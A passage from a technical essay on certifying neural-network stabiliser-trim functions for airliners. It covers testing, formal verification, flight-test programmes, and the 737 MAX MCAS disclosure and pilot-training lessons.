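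RoMA doesn't remove the need for 3 billion hours of testing. A probability of 10⁻⁹ lies about six standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. A few thousand samples would almost never include a point that far out, so a normality test on the scores can check only the middle of the curve. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores are not always normal and that the result depends on how the samples are chosen. RoMA also gives a probability per changed input, not per flight hour. It suits networks that choose between a few answers better than one that outputs an angle.

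### What simulation can add

Simulation lets testers choose events such as tail icing, a frozen vane or a stall, and repeat them many times without risk. They can also rerun any test with one thing changed and everything else the same.

Restricting when the network can trim can reduce the number of simulated hours needed to test it. Suppose a separate device, built to written rules, prevents the network from trimming except at a high angle of attack, where the aircraft spends one flight hour in 1,000. To keep the overall failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the network needs a failure rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour in those conditions. Testing this takes 3 million simulated hours instead of 3 billion, or about 12 days on a thousand computers that each run ten times faster than real time. But if the aircraft spends one hour in 100 at a high angle of attack, the same testing supports an overall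 limit of only 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, ten times worse than the testers think. Boeing's assumption that the 737 MAX would rarely leave its normal range similarly raised the failure rate allowed for MCAS.

It is harder to show that the simulator is right. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers should show when a network learns by trial and error in a simulator. The simulator has to reproduce the real dynamics, cover the conditions of use and generate inputs in the same form as the real sensors. Training also has to revisit important situations often enough. An independent team writes a verification plan that the developers cannot see while building the network.

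The hidden plan is a good safeguard against developers tuning a network to its tests, but it doesn't help if both teams use the same faulty model of airflow near the stall. Imrie and colleagues demonstrate their method on a simulated wheeled vehicle that has to reach its destination at least 60 per cent of the time. The example makes the method clear, but engineers can learn little from it about how to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

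Recent work on aircraft shows the same dependence on the simulator. *An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a controller that Turkish Aerospace developed to recover its Hurjet jet trainer from extreme attitudes. The network learned without external constraints in a simulation based on the company's model of the aircraft. Company experts judged its recoveries optimal and better than those of conventional methods. Their assessment is a reason to investigate the controller further, but the experts, the aircraft model and the simulator all came from the company that developed it.

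### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification checks a network mathematically instead of by sampling. Engineers specify a range of inputs and an output that must never occur, and a program called a solver searches the range for an input that produces that output. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the output cannot occur anywhere in the range, including between the points of any test grid. If such an input does exist, the solver returns it.

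The step in which a neuron replaces a negative sum with zero is called ReLU, written ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Here is a tiny trim network with one input and two such neurons:

u = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x from 0 to 3

Suppose the trim command in degrees is u = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), where x lies between 0 and 3, and u must never exceed 1. The quickest check works out the range of each term separately. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 3, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 2, so the interval bounds on u are 0 − 2 = −2 and 3 − 0 = 3. Because the upper bound is greater than 1, the check can't confirm that the command stays within its limit.

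The bounds are correct but loose. They allow the first part to be 3 while the second is 0, although the first needs x = 3 and the second needs x to be at most 1. A solver can avoid this by splitting the problem at the point where the second neuron switches on:

- If x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron gives 0, so u = x and lies between 0 and 1.
- If x is between 1 and 3, both neurons are on, so u = x − (x − 1) = 1.

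The true range is 0 to 1, and the property holds. If the limit had been 0.9 degrees, the solver would have returned a counterexample such as x = 0.95.

Splitting alone is not enough, because in the second case separate intervals would give 1 to 3 for the first neuron and 0 to 2 for the second, and therefore −1 to 3 for the command. The solver has to keep the formulas so that the two x terms cancel, or else cut the input range into pieces 0.01 wide, which would bring the interval bounds to within about 0.01 of the true bounds. Cutting the range this way takes 300 pieces for one input, but about 2.4 trillion for five.

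Each neuron that can be on or off doubles the number of possible cases. With 300 neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, too many for any computer to check one by one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The paper's solver, also called Reluplex, usually needs to check far fewer cases. It treats each neuron's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows them to be inconsistent. It then corrects the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only after five attempts to correct it. As it runs, it tightens the bounds on the other neurons. Often, splitting about a tenth of the neurons was enough for the bounds to determine whether each of the rest was on or off.

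### The ACAS Xu proofs

Katz and colleagues tried the solver on ACAS Xu, a drone collision-avoidance system in which networks replace lookup tables. An array of 45 networks took less than 3 megabytes of memory, compared with more than 2 gigabytes for the tables. Each network had five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, 300 ReLU neurons in six layers, and five outputs, which scored four possible turns and "clear of conflict". Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of encounters could rule out a wrong answer between the tested points.

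The researchers checked ten properties. The times below are for all the networks together.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores below a threshold (lower is better) | 45 | Proved for 41, time ran out for 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
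| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Time ran out | Not given |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
| Three other checks for consistent advice | 1 each | Proved for all | 5 to 50 hours |

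The last counterexample was a real error in which the network disagreed with the lookup table, as simulations had also suggested. The developers planned to retrain the network. A counterexample like this is more useful to an engineer than an error rate because it gives the exact conditions in which the network goes wrong.

The 35 counterexamples to the second property are more awkward. The developers decided the behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. They may have been right, but they changed their view of the requirement after seeing the result. On a certified aircraft, someone independent would need to approve that kind of decision.

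Proofs took longer for larger input regions. The researchers tested whether small changes to a given input could change the advice. For one input, the solver took 6 seconds to rule this out for changes of up to 0.01 and four hours for changes of up to 0.1. They could prove a similar property for all inputs at once only on small networks. The solver also used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. It limited the rounding errors but could not guarantee that they never affected an answer. A manufacturer relying on such a proof at level A would have to show that rounding had not made it wrong.

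### Proofs and safety nets since 2025

Network size is still the main limit on formal verification. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, concludes that formal verification gives guarantees but scales badly. It is also hard to apply to properties that can't be expressed mathematically. Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. Researchers are still extending the original solver. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, extends it to the convolutional networks that process images.

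A trim network can be much smaller than these. The earlier example, with five inputs and two layers of 50 neurons, has a third as many neurons as one ACAS Xu network, so a solver could probably prove a limit on its command. Engineers could also give the solver two copies of the network, let their angle-of-attack inputs differ by up to one degree, and check whether the commands could differ by more than 0.2 degrees. The two copies have 200 neurons in total, which a solver could plausibly handle, though the difficulty also depends on the weights and the size of the input region. This check would address the FAA's concern about sensitivity much better than sampling would.

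Another approach is to check the network at every point on a grid of inputs and store the right answer wherever the network is wrong. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues tested this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) on HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source versions of horizontal and vertical collision avoidance. For each input, the computer first looks in the table of stored corrections and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

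| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Share of points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the correction tables | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

Both would fit on a recent flight management computer with 512 MB of memory, while the original tables need at least 4 GiB. Because the correction table corrects every network error on the grid, a worse network makes the system larger but no less accurate there. The researchers argue that this satisfies several of EASA's objectives, including the one on generalisation, without any statistics, though this is their own interpretation and not an approval from EASA.

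The guarantee holds only at the grid points. The computer moves any input that falls between them to the nearest point and uses the answer stored or calculated there. A 2021 study that Christensen and colleagues review proved agreement over small boxes of continuous inputs, but only for fixed speeds and one value of the time to conflict. The new systems are also much simpler than real ones. HCAS assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, and the researchers estimate that a full-scale version of the horizontal system would have about 10,000 times as many states per network.

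The nearest-point rule would be a particular problem for trim because the command could jump whenever the aircraft crossed from one grid point to the next. If the grid had 50 values of angle of attack across 25 degrees, neighbouring points would be about half a degree apart. A finer grid would reduce the jumps but enlarge the table.

A safety net also needs a complete table of correct answers, which may not exist for a new trim function that operates near the stall. If a manufacturer had such a table, the network would only compress a function that engineers could already check.

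### From the network to the aircraft

Even a perfect proof about the ACAS Xu networks would not show that aircraft following their advice avoid each other, a question Katz and colleagues left open. The same limitation applies to trim. A solver could easily have proved that no single MCAS command exceeded 2.5 degrees, but the accidents involved a series of commands that each obeyed that limit.

To prove something about the aircraft, engineers have to include its motion. They start with a range of speeds, attitudes and stabiliser positions, then calculate every command the network could give and every state the aircraft could be in half a second later. That set of states becomes the input for the next step. Each calculation has to overestimate the set slightly to be safe, and the overestimates accumulate. If the set grew by an unnecessary 5 per cent at each step, it would be nearly 19 times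 too large after 30 seconds, and would probably include crashes that could never happen.

Researchers have produced proofs of this kind for the collision-avoidance systems HCAS and VCAS, according to Christensen and colleagues, who also cite a comparison of tools that found none both complete and able to handle large problems. Fairly simple geometry describes two aircraft passing each other, but not the motion of an aircraft with ice on its tail, and a proof based on the wrong equations would not apply to the real aircraft. The pilot is harder still to include, since nobody has a reliable equation for how a person pulls on the column while trying to understand several alarms.

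### Learned and adaptive controllers in flight

Flight tests include what the proof leaves out. The table lists the main programmes, none of which tested a learned function that trims an airliner's stabiliser. The fighters used in some of these programmes control pitch by moving the whole horizontal tail.

| Aircraft | Frozen or adaptive | Authority | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-15, from 1999 | Frozen network at first, later adaptive | Estimated the aircraft's characteristics, with little influence on the controls | No real test of adaptive control |
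| F-15, 2006 to 2008 | Adaptive network | Added to a conventional controller's commands | Roll oscillations with some faults |
| F/A-18, adaptive control | Adaptive, by written rules | Added to a conventional controller's commands | Benefits varied with the simulated failure |
| F/A-18, fuel saving | Adaptive, by written rules | Moved ailerons and flaps in steady flight | Narrow test conditions |
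| Cessna Citation, 2022 and 2023 | Adaptive, learning in flight | One axis at a time, without pilot commands | 5 of 21 trials failed |
| X-62A, from 2022 | Frozen in flight, revised between flights | Flew the aircraft in combat manoeuvres | Many software changes, so little evidence for any one version |

#### NASA's F-15 and F/A-18

NASA and Boeing spent ten years on the F-15 programme, which Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*. In the first phase, neural networks estimated how the aircraft would respond to its controls. From 2003 the networks could update their estimates in flight, but the flight controls never made full use of the estimates. A bad estimate could therefore do little harm, but the flights did not show whether the estimates were good enough to rely on for controlling the aircraft.

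In the second phase, the network did affect the controls. A conventional controller used a model of the aircraft to calculate how far to move each surface, and the network added a correction when the aircraft did not respond as the model predicted. Pilots compared the aircraft with and without the network while engineers reproduced the effects of damage and faulty control surfaces. The pilots could return to the normal flight controls if necessary.

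The network improved pitch control when the aircraft had structural damage. With faulty surfaces, the results ranged from a slight improvement in pitch to occasional pilot-induced oscillations in roll. These occur when the pilot corrects a movement, the aircraft responds late or too strongly, and the next correction makes the movement larger. An adaptive controller can make this worse by adjusting itself while the pilot adapts too. *Towards Validation of an Adaptive Flight Control Simulation Using Statistical Emulation* gives this mutual adaptation as one reason such systems are difficult to validate.

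Engineers changed the network's inputs, made its learned corrections fade over time, and stopped it reacting to very small errors. Emami and colleagues report that the 2009 results were much better. The changes were sensible, but the engineers only discovered the need for them in flight, after years of simulation. The equivalent problem in a trim function would be a pilot and a network alternately moving the stabiliser, each correcting slightly too much.

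NASA turned to simpler designs in 2009, and by 2011 it had flown three adaptive controllers of increasing complexity on a modified F/A-18. All three worked on top of a conventional controller that did not adapt. The simplest had one adjustable number for pitch and one for roll. Two test pilots flew demanding tasks with simulated failures, partly to expose bad interactions between the pilot and the controller. The benefits depended on the failure and the design. With so few adjustable numbers, engineers can at least plot each one against time and see what the controller was doing, which is much harder with a network.

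NASA also used an F/A-18 to look for trim settings that saved fuel in flight. An algorithm moved the ailerons and the leading-edge and trailing-edge flaps slightly, estimated the effect on fuel flow, and then moved them in the direction that reduced it. It reached the same setting from several starting points, and that setting used about 3 per cent less fuel than the normal one. Engineers had written the search rule, so the function was adaptive but not a neural network. It worked in steady flight while other controls kept the aircraft balanced.

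This is probably the closest of these experiments to a commercial reason for learned trim. It also illustrates a risk of rewarding a function only for saving fuel. The setting that saves the most fuel need not leave the most elevator travel for an emergency, and the reward would not account for that margin.

#### The Cessna Citation

The most detailed published results come from a Cessna Citation II, a small business jet that Delft University of Technology and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) use for research. In *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (2024), Konatala, Milz and colleagues list the outcome of all 21 trials, including the failures. Their longer conference paper, from the same year and with almost the same title, describes the flights as the first of their kind in this category of aircraft.

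The controller began each trial with no information about the aircraft. For 20 to 25 seconds it moved a control surface in a set pattern and measured the response. It used these measurements to estimate a simple model, calculated the optimal control movements for following a desired rate of pitch or roll, and then tried to follow that rate. It controlled one axis at a time, using the elevator for pitch and the ailerons or rudder for roll. The experiment did not involve the stabiliser, and the computer generated the commands instead of taking them from the pilot's stick. The engineers tested the system on the ground first, agreed airspace limits with the pilots and erased everything the controller had learned after each trial.

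Five trials failed. In three, the controller was trying to roll the aircraft and either oscillated or let it drift from level flight. In the other two, it was controlling pitch and had learned a model with the wrong sign. Simplified to one step, the model is:

change in pitch rate = G × change in elevator

A positive elevator angle pushes the nose down, so G is negative. If G is −0.5, for example, the controller should move the elevator by −2 degrees to raise the nose at 1 degree a second from level flight. If it has estimated G as +0.5, it moves the elevator by +2 degrees instead, and the nose drops at 1 degree a second. The error has grown from 1 to 2 degrees a second, so the next movement is +4 degrees. Unless something corrects the model, the error doubles with every step.

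In the ten early trials, the controller learned a model and froze it before trying to fly, so the model could not be corrected during flight. Five of these trials failed. In the remaining 11, the controller continued to learn while flying, and all of them succeeded. Continuous learning may explain the difference, but the team had also gained experience with the settings and had found that some of the learning periods were too short. With only 11 successes, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the improved controller fails in fewer than about 24 per cent of trials.

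The last few trials tested whether the controller could adapt to a different aircraft configuration. It controlled roll with the landing gear down and with the flaps at 15 and 40 degrees, although it received no information about the changes, and it oscillated slightly at 40 degrees. The pilots had made each change and trimmed the aircraft before switching the controller on. These trials therefore show that it can learn an unfamiliar configuration from the start, but not that it could handle a sudden change in the middle of a manoeuvre, as a failure would cause.

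For a trim function, getting the sign of G wrong would be much more dangerous than estimating its size poorly. A written rule could guard against a sign error by fixing the sign and letting the controller learn only the size, but the controller would then be somewhat less able to adapt to unusual damage.

#### The X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 on which the US Air Force can test different flight control software. Neural networks first flew it in December 2022. In 2023, they flew it in close combat practice against another F-16 flown by a pilot. Engineers had trained the networks in simulation, and they did not keep learning in flight. The networks had far more authority than any of the other controllers here, but two safety pilots were on board and could take over at any time. The US defence research agency DARPA announced in 2024 that the safety pilots had not needed to take over during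 the combat tests.

DARPA also said that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of software over 21 flights. This is impressive development work, because engineers could find a problem in one flight and try a correction in the next. The flights are much weaker evidence for certification, because they did not test the same function 21 times. The agency published little about how the networks performed or what went wrong.

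### What a level A trim function would still need

If a manufacturer froze a trim network with full authority and flew it for 1,000 hours without a dangerous command, far longer than the Citation trials, it could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of such commands was below 3 × 10⁻³ per hour. The limit for catastrophic failures is 3 million times lower. No affordable flight-test programme could demonstrate a rate that low, so flight tests would mainly serve to check the simulator.

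For checking the simulation, a few hundred well-chosen flight manoeuvres could be more useful than thousands of hours in cruise. Engineers would predict the aircraft's response to each trim command near the stall, at high speed and at extreme loadings, then compare it with the measured response. Good agreement would support the simulation at those points. The simulation would remain untested for combinations of conditions that are too dangerous to fly, where a wrong command does the most harm.

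A proof could cover the network's part of the problem much better. The manufacturer would need a solver whose answers are reliable despite rounding, and a list of properties that includes repeated commands and the stabiliser's total movement as well as the size of a single command. The regulator would also have to accept those proofs in place of structural coverage, which no regulator has done at level A.

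With current methods, these requirements rule out a full-authority network. They look achievable for a small network behind an independent monitor, because the network then has to meet a less strict limit. Simulation can supply the failure-free hours, and the proofs can reduce how often the monitor intervenes.

The manufacturer would still have to find out how ordinary pilots react. Test pilots flew the F-15 and the F/A-18, and the Citation trials left out pilot commands. The oscillations on the F-15 came from the pilot and the network together, so neither a proof about the network nor a simulation without a pilot would have revealed them. If the manufacturer tested the runaway procedure in a simulator with ordinary crews, it would therefore have to check for such oscillations too.

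## What pilots need to know about the function

A simulator test with ordinary crews is fair only if those crews know as much about the trim function as airline pilots will. Pilots have to predict the function's behaviour well enough to notice when it is wrong, though they do not need its equations. They need to know when it acts, how far it moves the stabiliser, how the movement looks and feels, what stops it, and how the aircraft flies without it. Before the Lion Air accident, the 737 MAX manuals gave pilots none of this information about MCAS, so they could rely only on their experience of earlier 737s.

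| Question | What a pilot could expect from earlier 737s | What the original MCAS did |
|---|---|---|
| When does the trim move by itself in manual flight? | When the speed changes (speed trim) | When one sensor showed a high angle of attack with the flaps up |
| How far does it move? | By an amount that follows the change of speed | Up to 2.5 degrees, and again after each use of the thumb switches |
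| How does it look and feel? | The wheels turn and the column force changes | The same, but with a false reading the stick shaker ran too |
| What stops it? | Pulling against it, the thumb switches or the cutout switches | The thumb switches for five seconds, or the cutout switches for good |
| How does the aircraft fly without it? | The column gives a weaker cue about speed | The column is lighter than the rules allow near the stall and in tight turns |

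The most dangerous mistake was to guess wrongly what stops the trim, because a pilot who pulled back on the control column and waited for the trim wheels to stop let the mistrim grow.

### Why Boeing left MCAS out of the manuals

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous generation, the 737 NG, to move to the MAX after a short computer course and no simulator session. The FAA calls this Level B differences training, and it saves airlines money. Congressional investigators, quoted by AirInsight, found that a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, the first US customer, also obliged Boeing to give a discount if the airline's pilots needed more training.

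A new flight control function put approval of Level B pilot training for the 737 MAX at risk. Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed "culture of concealment" in 737 MAX design, report says* describes a Boeing email about a 2013 meeting, which warned that if Boeing emphasised MCAS as new, there might be a "greater certification and training impact". Boeing described MCAS to the FAA as an addition to speed trim. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) quotes a government audit which found that FAA engineers did not examine MCAS in much detail as a result.

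Boeing also argued on engineering grounds that the runaway-stabiliser procedure works without a diagnosis, and that a crew with a moving trim wheel should not have to work out which piece of software is responsible. It told the committee that crews could manage even repeated false activations with "well-understood piloting techniques and procedures".

Boeing's own assessment weakens this argument because it depended on what pilots knew. In November 2012, a Boeing engineer asked two test pilots whether "pilot training/knowledge" of the system would help pilots respond quickly enough to a runaway in a tight turn, or whether to rate the failure catastrophic. Boeing rated it hazardous. The documents that recorded this rating, which Boeing reissued six times between 2015 and 2018, state that it assumes pilots are trained to recognise the runaway. Pilots did practise a runaway in the simulator,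 but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the MAX course did not specifically teach them to recognise and correct a mistrim, or how the force needed to trim by hand changes with airspeed.

#### The FAA's part

The FAA questioned Level B because it was concerned that many small differences between the NG and the MAX might together require more training. Boeing replied that no earlier project had counted cumulative effects and that FAA guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this on 26 January 2016.

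At that time the draft crew manual still described MCAS. In March, Boeing redesigned the function to act at low speeds as well, which made it more powerful. Within hours of the redesign's approval, Boeing asked to remove references to MCAS from the manual, and the FAA agreed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no formal process to ensure that specialists in certification, operations, maintenance and human factors all agreed to the deletion. It also concluded that the FAA board responsible for training had received too little information about MCAS to judge what pilots needed, and could not have known that anything was missing.

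An internal Boeing email of 16 August 2016, included in the exhibits of a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, announced the Level B approval with five exclamation marks. *Statement of Michael Stumo* (2020), by a man whose daughter died on Ethiopian 302, quotes a more damaging message from November 2016, in which Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 wrote of "jedi-mind tricking regulators into accepting" less training. A jury acquitted the pilot of fraud in 2022. The emails are good evidence that Boeing was determined to avoid simulator training, but they do not show that everyone involved knew how dangerous MCAS was. The head of engineering on the MAX told the House committee that he had approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor.

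Disclosure alone might not have prevented the accidents. One Lion Air crew landed safely without ever having heard of MCAS, and the Ethiopian crew crashed despite having guidance written after the first accident. But the captain of Lion Air 610 countered MCAS more than 20 times without using the cutout switches. If he had known that it would activate again five seconds after each correction, he would have had a strong reason to use them.

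### Training and disclosure rules since 2020

The FAA required every US airline pilot to complete special training before flying the modified MAX. Its November 2020 training report sets out ground and flight training, including training on MCAS. Boeing revised or added eight procedures, covering a runaway stabiliser, a stabiliser that is out of trim or does not move, a failure of speed trim, and disagreements between sensors.

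Airline crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union tried out the training before the FAA accepted it. This improved on the original evaluation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had objected that neither Boeing's test pilots nor the FAA's evaluation pilots were typical of the pilots who would fly the aircraft. The usual validation flight put an experienced airline captain beside a test pilot and did not assess how the crew performed. The panel also wanted 737 pilots to practise with the manual trim wheel throughout the speed range, when they first qualify and in refresher courses.

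Congress changed the disclosure rules with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Fierce Electronics reports that the FAA now treats key changes to flight controls as major and has issued guidance on identifying the safety-critical information that manufacturers must disclose. A manufacturer would find it much harder to present a function like MCAS as a small addition to an existing system.

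However, these rules mainly concern what the manufacturer tells the FAA. Pilots benefit only if the information also reaches their manuals and training. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended a documented process for deciding what the manuals include, and agreement from all the disciplines before anyone removes the description of a function. GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), by human factors specialists at a manufacturers' association, found no guidance on how to validate the assumptions about crews used in safety assessments. It proposed an industry method for recording each assumption, including the training and knowledge it depends on, and testing it with representative pilots. This could lead to a simple rule that the manual must include anything the safety assessment relies on pilots knowing.

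### A manual entry for a fixed-rule function

The behaviour of the redesigned MCAS fits into three lines. This entry is an illustration and not for use in flight:

1. In manual flight with the flaps up, if both angle-of-attack sensors read high, the system trims nose-down once, by at most 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds.
2. The trim wheels turn and the column gets heavier to pull. Pulling back does not stop the movement, but the thumb switches interrupt it and the cutout switches end it.
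3. If the sensors disagree, the system switches off for the rest of the flight and SPEED TRIM FAIL appears. The column is then lighter than usual near the stall.

The entry leaves out some exceptions, such as that MCAS continues to operate on one sensor when the other's circuit fails, but it covers all five questions, and engineers can check every statement against the software or in flight. In the FAA's tests, the aircraft's stall behaviour met the rules with and without MCAS, which supports the entry's last line.

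A complete entry for the original MCAS would also have included the line "If you trim and release the switch, the system trims nose-down again after five seconds if the sensor still reads high." Anyone reviewing it would probably have asked what happens if the sensor is stuck.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes a discussion at Boeing about how MCAS would respond to a faulty sensor. On 13 June 2016, a test pilot found MCAS working against his trim inputs during a low-speed manoeuvre. When an engineer asked what a faulty angle-of-attack reading would do, a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another engineer did not consider the problem a safety issue, but noted that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up with a large mistrim. At a meeting on 22 June, participants decided to raise the angle at which MCAS acted in that manoeuvre and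 saw no need to redesign it for faulty sensors. Even within the project, not everyone knew what stopped MCAS. Writing the manual entry early and having someone check it against the software is an easy way to find such misunderstandings.

### The same entry for a learned function

Now suppose that a neural network does the same job behind the gate, authority limit and independent monitor described earlier, with the limit set at one degree. With invented numbers, the entry might be:

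1. In manual flight with the flaps up, at 180 to 300 knots and with both sensors above 10 degrees, the system may trim in either direction. It usually trims nose-down as the angle of attack rises.
2. Most movements are between 0.2 and 0.6 degrees, and the stabiliser cannot move more than one degree from where it started. The wheels turn and the column usually gets heavier. The thumb switches interrupt the movement, and a separate switch turns the system off.
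3. Outside these conditions, or if the monitor rejects a command, the system switches off and leaves the stabiliser where it is. Trim by hand, and expect a lighter column near the stall.

In this entry, "may", "usually" and "most" qualify the statements about behaviour that the network learned in training. The rest is worded as firmly as the MCAS entry, because engineers wrote the gate and the limit, and the switches work the same way whatever the network does.

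| Question | What the entry can state for a learned function |
|---|---|
| When does it act? | The exact domain, but only typical behaviour inside it |
| How far does it move the stabiliser? | An exact limit and a typical range |
| How does it look and feel? | Typical behaviour |
| What stops it? | An exact answer |
| How does the aircraft fly without it? | An exact answer, from flight tests with the function off |

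Suppose the function moves the trim once in every 100 flights, and 5 per cent of its movements fall outside the typical range. A pilot who makes 500 flights a year will see five movements a year, but an unusual one only about every four years. That is too rare for the pilot to learn what unusual movements are like. Yet a fleet that makes 1.5 million flights a year will have about 750 unusual movements a year, or two a day. The manual should therefore give pilots one response to any movement they do not understand, such as trimming back to balance and switching the system off. Pilots would then not have to judge whether the movement was justified.

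### Explanations for developers and for pilots

EASA's second concept paper distinguishes two kinds of explainability. "Development & post-ops" explainability, which comes under AI assurance, is for people who examine the system before or after flights. The people using the system need "operational" explainability, which comes under human factors. In a statement quoted by Halldale, EASA says operational explainability is meant to help operators "understand the system's limitations" and intervene safely.

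A developer of a trim network might want to see how much each input contributed to a command, and how much the command would change if the angle of attack were one degree higher. An accident investigator needs recordings of the inputs to rerun the frozen network and reproduce what it did. A pilot pulling on a heavy column has little use for either analysis, and needs to know within seconds whether the function is moving the stabiliser, how far the stabiliser has moved and how to stop it.

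| Remedy | What it gives the pilot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A simpler model | Behaviour the pilot can predict | May do the job less well |
| Stated limits | The worst case | Gives no sign that a movement within the limits is wrong |
| A display of activity and reason | The source of the movement | The reason can be wrong |
| Training on failure examples | Practice in recognising and correcting faults | Covers only the chosen examples |

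A simpler model helps pilots only if it is simple enough to remember. Engineers could replace the network with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about inputs such as speed and angle of attack. A tree that asks eight questions in a row can have 256 different outcomes. Engineers could check them all, but no pilot would memorise them, and the manual would still describe only what the function usually does.

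An indicator light for MCAS could have shown the MAX crews what was moving their trim, but the House committee found that Boeing had rejected one. A message giving the reason, such as "high angle of attack", would have correctly described why the software was acting, but the aircraft's angle of attack was not actually high. The message would also have agreed with the false stall warning. Showing the two angle-of-attack sensor readings side by side would have been more helpful, since they differed widely on both accident flights. The MAX did have an alert for such disagreements, but the FAA found that it worked only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge. Boeing has since made the alert work on every MAX.

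The reason displayed for a network's command may be unreliable even when the sensors are right. One method is to display a reason taken from a simple model built to imitate the network. If the two agree in 95 cases out of 100, the other five may well include the cases in which the network is behaving strangely. The pilot would then see a normal reason for an abnormal command. It is safer to display measurements, such as how far the function has moved the stabiliser since it started and whether the sensors agree.

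Stated limits are the most valuable of these remedies, because a separate device can enforce them even if the pilot has forgotten the manual and is not looking at the display. The other remedies help with errors inside the limits.

### Practising for faults that nobody announces

Training does not always carry over to a real emergency. Steve Casner, a NASA research psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested this with 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator, using emergencies the pilots already knew from training. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press summary of the experiment, all 18 performed impeccably when an emergency came as they had practised it, but their responses were less reliable and varied more from pilot to pilot when it came unexpectedly.

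These pilots at least knew the emergencies, whereas the MAX crews faced a function they had never heard of or had only read about in a bulletin, so the experiment probably understates the MAX crews' difficulty. The experiment is also too small to show that crews are as reliable as safety assessments assume. Even 18 successes out of 18 would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 15 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Boeing's "major" rating implied that crews fail no more than once in 10,000 times, and showing this would take about 30,000 crews without a single failure.

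According to an EASA study of startle and surprise, surprised pilots can abandon well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind. Training that always presents the same fault at the same point in the flight does little to prepare them for this. Instructors can vary the timing, the accompanying alarms and the fault itself, so that pilots practise recognising a problem as well as correcting it.

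More examples will not cover every situation. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, an FAA-funded review, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue that "if-then" checklists will eventually be insufficient because advanced aircraft can be in too many different states to list. They want training to develop pilots' ability to adapt as well. This is particularly relevant to a learned function, whose errors may follow no pattern. But improvising takes time, which a fast-moving stabiliser may not leave, so pilots' adaptability is a good second defence behind a limit on the stabiliser's movement.

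Practice can also teach the wrong habit. In stall training, pilots deliberately fly past the stall alarm to practise the recovery, and they might learn to respond less promptly to the alarm. Landman, Mol and colleagues (2022) used a simulator to study this risk in *Negative transfer of training*. Training for a learned trim function could have the opposite problem. If every trim movement in the simulator were a fault, pilots might learn to switch the function off whenever it acted, including near a real stall. Instructors would have to mix faults with correct movements. They could take the faults from commands that the monitor had blocked and from errors that developers had found with a solver.

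There seems to be no published experiment on how airline pilots cope with a learned trim function, or on whether explanations help them. A manufacturer could run one before certification. Some crews would get only the name of the function, others the three-line entry, and others the entry and a display. Each crew would then face an unannounced wrong trim movement during a busy climb. The experiment should measure whether crews restore balance in time, rather than how soon they first press the trim switch. With 20 crews in each group, an increase from 10 recoveries to 18 would be fairly convincing, since chance would produce a difference that large only about once in 70 experiments. An increase from 12 to 18 would be much less convincing, since chance would produce a difference that large about once in 15.

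### The pilots' objection to opaque systems

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' associations across Europe, opposes "black box" systems on aircraft. It defines these as systems whose inputs, processing and decisions people cannot understand or track. In its statement to Halldale, it asks that AI meet the same standards as any other aircraft system and that its workings be open to examination after a failure. It also warns that an AI system may keep producing outputs outside its intended domain without alerting anyone. The association would not at present give AI any operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical roles.

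Supporters of learned functions can correctly reply that pilots already rely on control laws they could not derive. An A320 pilot could not write down the equations that turn a sidestick movement into an elevator angle, but needs to know only what the aircraft will do when the stick moves, which protections apply and what changes if a computer fails.

Even when pilots cannot derive a conventional control law, its engineers can, and they can trace a command back to a requirement and explain why the command is there. Nobody can do this fully for a trained network. The pilot's trust therefore rests on test results and proofs about the network, which cover only the conditions and properties that someone thought to check.

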